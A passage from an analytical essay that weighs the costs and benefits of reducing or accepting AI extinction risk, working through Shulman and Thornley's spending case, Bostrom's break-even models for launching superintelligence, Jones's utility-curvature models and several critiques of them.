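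They propose a set of American programs against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that the programs would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, and the programs would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, they would save about 181,500 lives in expectation.

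Shulman and Thornley value these lives at $7 million each, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the country pays all the costs immediately and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion, of which about 80 percent, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. The program passes the test even though each of these choices makes it look worse. With a 0.5-point reduction, which they consider more realistic, and more usual values for a life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

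Most of the $400 billion would go to defenses against pandemics. They expect AI safety and governance to cost up to $10 billion, and on their most cautious figures this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That requirement is much smaller than Jones's, and a 1 percent risk is easily large enough to allow a reduction of that size.

The weak point is the assumption that the programs would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that the programs would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That seems reasonable, but it rests on judgment rather than evidence that the programs would be effective.

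They also explain why nobody has already done this if it's such a good deal. Almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but anyone who works for one bears much of the cost and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians have little to gain either, because few voters ask for protection against a danger they rarely think about.

### Whether this is Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you an astronomically large reward tomorrow. He is almost certainly lying, but if the reward is large enough, even a minuscule chance that he's telling the truth gives the deal a positive expected value. Critics sometimes say that arguments about AI catastrophe rest on the same mistake of letting vast stakes outweigh a tiny probability.

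The usual answer to the comparison with Pascal's wager is that the probabilities aren't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports what people who work in AI safety said when asked how likely human extinction was in the next decade. They gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 percent, and nobody said one in a sextillion.

*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026) points out that a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that your action makes a difference, so a high probability of catastrophe isn't enough to rule one out. Even if doom were certain, it would be foolish to pay a wizard who had a one in 10²⁰ chance of preventing it. The important number is therefore how much the spending reduces the risk. For a government that adopts Shulman and Thornley's program, the reduction is at least one in 1,000.

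If 1,000 people contribute equally to lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, each has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that a chance this small is still ordinary, because people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks.

The philosophers Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan give another answer in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. They think we can discount the mugger's offer if many other possibilities are symmetric to it. For example, some other stranger might be planning to reward you for keeping your wallet. AI safety work would have the same problem if it were as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. This is conceivable, since Musk himself says that his founding of OpenAI sped up AI. But people can usually find some evidence about whether a particular project helps,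 and they can't do that with the mugger.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, from September 2026, makes a related complaint that almost any cost seems tolerable once a calculation includes human extinction. That would be true if the loss were infinite, but some precautions are too expensive when the loss is valued at $10 million for each person alive. For example, Shulman and Thornley conclude from their cautious figures that the United States shouldn't pay alone for a hypothetical measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

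In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, according to the same article. They calculated that the reaction couldn't sustain itself, and the first test went ahead three years later. Their example is a good argument for prioritizing a possible catastrophe before anyone knows whether it's likely, because the calculations cost almost nothing compared with the bomb and there was no safe way to find out by experiment.

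### Other dangers above one percent

If a 1 percent risk is enough to make something a priority, nuclear war and engineered pandemics would probably qualify as well as AI. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 percent and the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 3 percent. His estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI is 10 percent.

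The world can have several priorities, and the 2023 statement only calls for AI to be one of them. Whether they conflict depends on how much each costs. A rich country can easily afford several programs that each cost a tenth of 1 percent of GDP. But if seven dangers each required 15.8 percent, the total would exceed GDP.

When money is limited, the next dollar is best spent where it removes the most risk, which may not be on the most probable catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and estimate that spending on catastrophic risks from AI was less than $100 million a year when they wrote. A neglected problem often has cheap solutions that nobody has tried yet, but it may also be neglected because nobody knows what to do about it.

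Precautions can also make each other less valuable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered virus infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first probability would reduce the total by half a percentage point, as would an early-warning system that halves the second. But if a country already has the warning system, the safer laboratories reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. The same applies to AI, because one of the main fears is that someone will use it to design a virus. Good pandemic defenses would remove part of that danger, which strengthens the case for funding them and slightly weakens the case for the next AI safety program.

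### Whether it draws attention from present harms

Some critics worry less about nuclear war than about the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) answers that editorial, and its title fairly summarizes the threshold argument that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

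Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about existential risk from AI displaces worry about its immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were or how much they would matter.

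The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was close to zero and in the opposite direction. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

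These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about legislators and journalists, who have limited time and may have to choose between two hearings or two stories. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after participants read a few headlines, and no participant had to divide a budget.

Talk of extinction may instead fail to move people at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They find that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone who thinks extinction is the greatest danger may therefore gain more support by talking about those issues, at least if the same laws would also help prevent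 extinction.

### Why an important danger may not be urgent

According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble to the 2023 statement referred to "important and urgent risks from AI". A danger is important if there is a lot to lose and people can do something about it. It is urgent if waiting would make it much harder to prevent, either because the danger is near or because the remedy takes a long time.

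Suppose we knew that one catastrophe would come in 2050 unless people took a precaution that needs 20 years of work, and another would come in 2035 unless they took one that needs two years. They would have to start work on the first precaution by 2030, but could wait until 2033 to start on the second. The 2050 catastrophe is therefore more urgent, even though it is further away.

In Jones's model, the best spending is 16.9 percent of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 10.2 percent if it's 20 years away. Five years at the higher rate leaves a risk of 0.78 percent, and 20 years at the lower rate leaves 0.62 percent. Correcting the units problem described earlier would change these figures, but a country with less time would still have to spend more each year and would still be left with more risk.

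The date also affects ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because governments discount distant benefits. At a 7 percent discount rate, Shulman and Thornley's program was worth $646 billion when the benefit came after ten years. If the benefit came after 25 years, the program would be worth about $234 billion, less than its $400 billion cost. With the same 25-year delay but a 3 percent discount rate, it would still be worth about $600 billion. So someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2050s can agree that the risk is 1 percent or more and still reasonably disagree about how much to spend now.

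People disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will arrive. In a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, machine learning researchers collectively gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In September 2026, a whistleblower from Anthropic said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The two forecasts are compatible, since an even chance by 2059 leaves room for a substantial chance much sooner. Planning only for 2059 would leave the world unprepared if such AI came earlier.

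Waiting can also lead to a better-informed decision because, as Lashkari notes, people learn about the danger as they adopt the technology. This is a good reason to postpone measures that are expensive and hard to reverse, but not research, treaties or new regulators, which take years to produce results and would often be useful whatever people learn. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement, its director Dan Hendrycks similarly said it was "not too early" to set up institutions, since the public hadn't been paying attention to pandemics before Covid-19.

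A risk that is urgent for governments may make little difference to how one person should plan. The Irish Times asked whether it still makes sense to pay into a pension if there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by 2030. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper she thinks such forecasts do more harm than good. Even someone who believes the forecast should probably keep paying, because there is a 90 percent chance that AI won't have killed them by 2030, and they will need money in retirement.

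## The case that the benefits justify accepting the risk

Jones, Shulman and Thornley ask how much people should pay to avoid a catastrophe, and mostly leave out what people would gain if AI went well. That gain could be enormous for anyone who would otherwise die of old age or disease. Some people think it justifies a risk far higher than 20 percent.

Nick Bostrom gives the fullest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The working paper shocked some of his readers, because his earlier work did a lot to make people take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. He still thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, but this paper is about a narrower question than his earlier work: when should superintelligence arrive if we consider only the interests of people already alive?

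### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, where a healthy person risks everything for no good reason. Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. Bypass surgery could kill him, but if it works he gets many more years in better health. He might reasonably accept the operation, or wait a little if a better surgeon is on the way.

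The fatal condition in this comparison is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and Bostrom assumes these deaths will continue without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

He expects an aligned superintelligence to speed up medicine so much that it could cure all diseases and return old people to youthful health. For example, doctors might regrow the neurons a patient has lost to Alzheimer's. Superintelligence could also help governments avoid wars and defend against new biological weapons. He therefore sees danger both in developing it and in going without it.

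A patient who dies in surgery leaves everyone else alive, whereas a failed launch would also kill the patient's children and prevent any later generations. For this reason, one critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the two cases weren't even remotely alike. The comparison works best for a person who is old or ill and thinking only about himself.

### Launching now or never

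Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average if nobody launched it. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.

He assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone's chance of dying per year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Most deaths in that group have external causes such as accidents. A person whose risk stayed at that level would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

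If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Let p be the probability of failure. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 more years, which is an improvement if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

or

p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This is the break-even risk, G/(G + L), with years of life as the unit. The loss L is the 40 years people would have had anyway, and the gain G is the other 1,360. Dividing 1,360 by 1,400 gives 97.1 percent again. The threshold is so high because the gain is 34 times as large as the loss.

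Bostrom also gives a general formula, which allows life to become better as well as longer:

p < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

Here m₀ and q₀ are the mortality hazard and the quality of a year of life without superintelligence, and m₁ and q₁ are the same quantities after a successful launch. Someone with a constant hazard of m lives another 1/m years on average, so a life without superintelligence is worth q₀/m₀ and a life after a successful launch is worth q₁/m₁. The fraction in the formula is the first value divided by the second. If quality stays the same, the fraction is 40/1,400, as before.

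The paper also considers a much less favorable case, in which a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, perhaps because nobody manages to stop aging. The gain is then 20 years and the loss is still 40, so the break-even risk is 20/60, or 33.3 percent. The table shows how both results change if life also gets better:

| Quality of life after success | Break-even risk if people live 1,400 more years | Break-even risk if people live 60 more years |
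|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Even the lowest figure is well above Musk's 10 to 20 percent and about equal to Alexander's 33 percent. At a 10 percent risk, a successful launch breaks even if it raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 44.4, because 0.9 × 44.4 is about 40. At 20 percent, it has to reach 50 years. So someone with a fairly low p(doom) can dismiss predictions of 1,400-year lives as ridiculous and still conclude from the model that launching is worth the risk.

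In this model, p is the probability that AI kills everyone. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of launching a misaligned one could be even higher. Christiano's 20 percent estimate for most people dying is therefore a much better match for p than his 46 percent estimate for an irreversibly spoiled future.

### Accepting the risk when the odds are bad

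Bostrom's argument, unlike optimism about the odds, doesn't depend on p(doom) being below 50 percent. Musk wants to go ahead because he thinks abundance is the most likely outcome. Bostrom's argument can favor launching even for someone with a p(doom) of 90 percent, who thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. If success means 1,400 more years of life, a 10 percent chance of success gives people an average of 140 more years, which is more than three times what they can expect now. Someone can therefore support launching without being optimistic, just as a patient can agree to an operation that will probably kill him.

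This also suggests an answer to Minton Beddoes's question about the rocket that might blow up. Most people would refuse to board it because they are fine on the ground. On Bostrom's view, they should remember that everyone on the ground will die too, though usually decades later.

The same numbers make safety extremely valuable. Cutting the risk by one percentage point before launch adds 1 percent of 1,400 years, or 14 years, to everyone's life expectancy. So a person who would accept a 97 percent risk if the only alternative were never launching should still work very hard to reduce it. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, which allow for waiting while safety improves, the best choice is often to delay by months or a few years.

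### What delay costs in lives

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 62 million preventable deaths. That number changes little if new treatments take a decade to reach everyone, because a year's delay at the start makes every later step a year late.

One supporter of Bostrom's paper argued on LessWrong that pausing AI would probably do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that the forum's members avoid taking this harm seriously even though they and their parents are among those who might die waiting. Another participant objected that delaying a benefit isn't the same as doing harm. In their example, a factory that gives you cancer has harmed you, but a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure has only failed to help you.

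The supporter answered that a government that forbids the research is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. I find this partly persuasive, since a ban is something people do to other people. But ordinary surgery endangers only the patient. The supporter also admitted that his case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low, so he was relying on a forecast that Bostrom's model doesn't require.

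If a launch has an 80 percent chance of success, delaying it by a year causes about 50 million deaths in expectation (80 percent of 62 million). By Gowers's arithmetic, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point prevents about 80 million. A year's delay therefore prevents more deaths among people alive today than it causes if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, for example from 20 percent to 19.3 percent. That is a fairly modest reduction, though a badly designed pause might not achieve it.

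Bostrom's numbers exaggerate the harm of a short delay. He assumes a remaining life expectancy of 40 years and a constant mortality hazard, which means that 2.5 percent of people die each year. That would be 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today are too young to face such a high risk of death yet. The simplification doesn't affect the comparison between launching now and never launching, which depends only on average lifespans.

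### What the paper sets aside

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, in practice the people alive today. Extinction is a far greater loss on the impersonal view, which also counts people who will exist only if humanity survives. In 2003 he argued that, on that view, even a very long delay could be worth it if it made an existential catastrophe less likely.

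He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" subjects, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds, and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks these subjects matter but would obscure simpler points. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and attempts to control the timing could backfire. In a note above the LessWrong version, he says that he had planned to cover the impersonal view too, and that this work might never get done.

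These qualifications don't satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In his essay *Full speed ahead!*, he attacks the paper and says the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer the objection that the paper is reckless by saying he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the other for a future that may never come.

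Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly predicted on LessWrong that people would quote the paper as support for speeding up AI development and, when challenged, point to its narrow assumptions. Bostrom agreed this was plausible. He said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view, so it's worth finding out what it implies. Philosophers often study a complicated question one part at a time.

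That seems a good defense of doing the research but a weaker one of how he wrote it up. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed to the paper's unconditional statement that the right comparison for superintelligence is surgery, not Russian roulette. Bostrom replied that the limitation to existing people is in the title. The abstract mentions it too, but in the phrase "person-affecting stance", which most people have never heard. *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a post on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, passed on the abstract without explaining the phrase.

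Habryka also thought the person-affecting view leads to absurd results. Earlier generations who followed it would, given the means, have gambled humanity's survival on a very small chance of immortality. People alive today are presumably glad that nobody in the Middle Ages had the means. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 3 percent chance of success is enough to make such a gamble worthwhile.

### Killing 97 percent to extend the lives of 3 percent

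According to a footnote in the paper, p(doom) can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. One reader noticed that, on this reading, life expectancy can rise even when most people are killed. If a government could give 3 percent of the population 1,400 more years each by killing the other 97 percent today, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 (0.03 × 1,400), but almost everyone would consider this an atrocity.

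Bostrom replied that he never meant the model to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It shows only that average life expectancy rises at any risk below that level, and it leaves out other things that matter, including how years of life are distributed. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. The killing would also leave some people with very long lives and others with none, and many people care about that inequality.

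The reader answered that the same problem affects Bostrom's later models, only with different percentages. He also argued that the gamble with everyone's life is worse than the mass killing if we care even slightly about future generations, because the killing would leave 3 percent of humanity, who could rebuild, while the gamble has a 97 percent chance of leaving nobody.

Bostrom is right that exposing people to a risk can be different from killing them. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on 100 patients knows that some will probably die, and we don't call this murder. But that is partly because each patient agreed to the operation, and nobody has asked the world's population. The objection also shows why, as Bostrom accepts, an increase in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

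### What people want besides a longer life

Kulveit mainly objected that the paper treats living people as if they cared only about the length and quality of their own lives. Most people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and many want to live in a world they can understand. These wishes belong to people who exist now, so even a person-affecting view could count them.

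Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss families. Concern for children and grandchildren favors waiting, because they have more years to lose, while concern for aging parents favors hurrying, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He also said that AI could help people understand the world better, and that most people already treat their devices as black boxes. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis.

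That last wish is the most important one, because no opposite wish cancels it out. People discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about how strong it is. One defender of the paper pointed to falling birth rates and to a study in which people, when asked directly, didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka answered that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would regard worldwide infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom responded that governments spend far less on such things than on their current citizens.

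We can put a wish like this into the model. Let V be the number of years of their own life that a person would give up to make sure humanity continues, and assume that it will continue without superintelligence. Extinction then costs that person 40 + V years, while the gain from success is still 1,360. The break-even risk becomes

1,360/(1,400 + V).

Someone who would give up all 40 of their remaining years for humanity has a V of at least 40. This lowers their break-even risk only slightly, from 97.1 percent to at most 94.4 percent. But if success brings only 20 extra years, the same person's break-even risk falls from 33.3 percent to at most 20/(60 + 40), or 20 percent, which is the top of Musk's range. Anyone who would turn down 1,360 extra years if accepting them meant the end of humanity has a V of at least 1,360, so their break-even risk is below 50 percent even if success brings that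 many years. I suspect many people would turn that offer down.

Häggström also doubts that people want long lives enough to gamble for them. He expects the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, with no survey to support it. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those patients clearly valued staying alive, even in poor health, but people so reluctant to give up the time they have may also be the least willing to risk it for a longer life.

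### Whether superintelligence would deliver such long lives

Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence would have an excellent chance of extending life radically. Other critics doubted Bostrom's life expectancy figure of 1,400 years. He replied that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy could rise despite a high risk. He considers the figure cautious if the launch succeeds, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people. The precise number hardly matters in the simplest model, where the break-even risk would still be 90 percent if people lived only 400 more years.

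Who gets the extra years matters much more. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived that long. The average lifespan across eight billion people would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would be about one in 80,000.

However, a launch can pass the model's test even if few people have access to the benefits. Suppose 1 percent of people get 1,400 years and everyone else still gets 40. The average is 53.6 years, so a launch with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone gives an expected 42.9 years, which passes because it is more than 40. But 99 percent of people would take that risk without gaining any years. Bostrom discusses how age, health and poverty affect the best launch date, but he leaves the question of which countries and people would benefit most outside the paper's scope. The surgery comparison depends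 on that question because it assumes that the patient who takes the risk is also the one who stands to benefit.

The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Some commenters worried more about a small group using an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever, which could be worse than death for those ruled. If that outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, L would be 1,440 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be about 49 percent. Here p is the probability of permanent misery, which could be much lower than the probability of extinction.

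Finally, people might get longer lives without superintelligence. Weaker AI systems could speed up medical research without the same dangers, and one commenter suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good reason to launch superintelligence later. But he noted that research on aging has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though he thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough.

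The paper says that effective anti-aging treatments could considerably delay the best launch date, but as one critic complained, it never estimates how likely such treatments are. The treatments would matter less to the choice between launching now and never launching. If ordinary medicine gave people another 200 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 200/1,400, or about 86 percent. But people who expected to live another 200 years could wait a few more decades for safety research before launching.

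## How the gains and losses are valued

Two people who both put p(doom) at 10 percent can disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. The break-even risk depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss. Estimating those requires deciding how much better a very rich life is than a comfortable one, how much less a benefit is worth if it comes later, and whether people who don't exist yet count. Reasonable-sounding answers can put the break-even risk below 3 percent or above 90 percent.

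### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

When Musk predicts "incredible abundance for all", he is mostly talking about wealth, which has diminishing marginal utility. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. (A journal published the paper in 2024, before his work on safety spending.) The answer depends heavily on a number called γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones writes the well-being from consuming c as

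u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), if γ is more than 1.

Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, with no upper limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being can never exceed ū. If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much.

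To find ū, we need the value of a year of life. A life valued at $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year. Jones's later paper on spending puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption. The following simple calculation uses that figure but isn't in either of his papers. If current consumption is 1, a year of life at today's standard of living has a value of 4.5, and the break-even risk is 1 − 4.5/(value of a year after success).

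| Curvature (γ) | Value of a year if consumption rises tenfold | Break-even risk | Value of a year with unlimited consumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 34% | no limit | 100% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 17% | 5.5 | 18% |
| 3 | almost 5 | 10% | 5 | 10% |

If two people both put p(doom) at 20 percent, the one with logarithmic utility should accept the gamble on AI for a tenfold rise in consumption, while the one with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 2 should refuse it even for unlimited wealth.

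### What Jones finds

In Jones's first model, society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year. Each year that it runs carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and nothing grows once it is off. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as the growth rate g exceeds the annual risk δ multiplied by v, so society should switch it off when

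v = g/δ.

Here g/δ is 10. Jones starts v at 6 instead of 4.5 because he puts consumption at about $40,000 in this paper. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for more money. The best policy for each curvature is:

| Curvature (γ) | Years the AI should run | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
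| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, so a 55-fold rise would be enormous. But the result in the first row depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. At 2 percent, g/δ is only 5, below the starting value of 6, and society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

His second model has a single risk at launch, which is closer to how most people think about p(doom). Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100. A successful launch raises growth to 10 percent, or else causes a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. It may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200. These are the break-even risks:

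| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10 percent growth, because both soon bring people close to the maximum well-being. With logarithmic utility, a singularity would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and says that economists usually assume more curvature. His singularity figures are lower than the 18 and 10 percent in the simple calculation mainly because people in his model keep getting richer without AI.

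### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate matters far more than making everyone infinitely rich, unless utility is close to logarithmic. Jones writes that longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk. More money makes each year slightly better, by less and less as people get richer, whereas a longer life adds whole years about as valuable as the ones people already have.

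If people cared equally about all future years, they would accept up to a 50 percent chance of death to double their lifespans. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, which lowers the acceptable risk. A constant annual benefit is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50, years of that benefit at the current 1 percent death rate, and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67, years at half that rate. The break-even risk from longer lives alone is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. In the table, growth adds only a few percentage points to this risk when γ is 2 or 3.

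Bostrom's 97 percent result is high because nearly all of the gain he counts is extra years of life. By the same reasoning, Musk's prediction of abundance is a poor reason to accept a 10 or 20 percent risk, and a prediction that AI will cure cancer and heart disease would be a much better one.

Years of life can have diminishing value too. Bostrom points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with $10,000 thrown in. He uses a curvature of 0.26 for years of life, based on research in health economics. In his simplest model, this would lower the break-even risk from 97 to about 93 percent. Lowering it to 50 percent would take a curvature of about 0.8. Bostrom doesn't give the 93 percent and 0.8 figures, but they follow from his assumptions. So a person who cares much less about the distant years of a very long life can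 reject his conclusion, but a mild preference for the early years isn't enough.

### Whether there is a limit to how good life can get

Jones's low break-even risks depend on an upper limit to well-being only slightly above the average American's current level. With a γ of 2 and his value of 6 for a year of life, the limit is 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better.

In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a post that explains and extends Jones's paper, Tom Houlden reports that the economist Philip Trammell has questioned this kind of limit. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't have bought today's medicines and electronics. New products may raise the limit, and a superintelligence would presumably invent many of them. If it raised the limit from 7 to 14, the break-even risk for unlimited consumption would rise from 14 percent to 57 percent, before allowing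 for ordinary growth.

Bostrom (2003) similarly argues in *Astronomical Waste* that wealth today has sharply diminishing value, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he adds that advanced technology might turn resources into well-being in new ways, such as by expanding people's mental abilities. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring more of today's comforts, such as a bigger house, will therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to bring a kind of experience that nobody has had yet.

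The value of growth also depends on how much a person already consumes. With a γ of 2 and no ordinary growth, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 29 percent for unlimited wealth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 7 percent. The formula fails for the very poor, because it wrongly gives a negative value to the life of someone who consumes a tenth of the average.

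### What happens if the economy grows without AI

Jones's first model makes AI look better than it should because it assumes society gets no growth unless it runs the AI. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, this shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent. With more sharply curved utility, it can be best never to switch the AI on. Adding the 2 percent growth makes less difference if AI would bring 30 percent growth.

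He also considers a six-month pause before switching on an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk. The pause lowers the annual risk by either a twentieth or a tenth. He finds the pause worthwhile only if curvature is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent.

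The pause helps least when people care least about growth, because these people would run the AI only briefly anyway. Under Jones's original formula, a society with a γ of 2 would switch this AI off after about five years, at a total risk of 5 percent, so a pause has little risk to remove. A society with logarithmic utility would run it for 80 years, until consumption was about 26 billion times as high as today. This is a good reason to be suspicious of logarithmic utility over such a large range.

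Houlden warns against taking his numbers literally. In 2025 he found an error in the code he used to calculate the best length of a pause, and reported that the corrected results favor pausing in some additional cases.

### Preferring benefits that come sooner

Many people would rather have something good now than the same thing later, even when they are sure to get it either way. Bostrom calls this a pure time preference. He keeps it separate from the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, which his models already include.

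At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. Discounting therefore removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life but leaves much of the value of the next few decades. Using this rate in Bostrom's formulas lowers the break-even risk for launching now instead of never from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Someone with a p(doom) of 60 percent could favor or oppose launching, depending only on how much they discount the future.

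Discounting also affects how long to wait. Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and each year of further work lowers that risk by a tenth. Bostrom's model, with an allowance for the quality of life after success, then gives these waiting times (worked out here, not taken from his paper):

| Quality of life after success | Best wait with no discounting | Best wait with a 3% discount rate |
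|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

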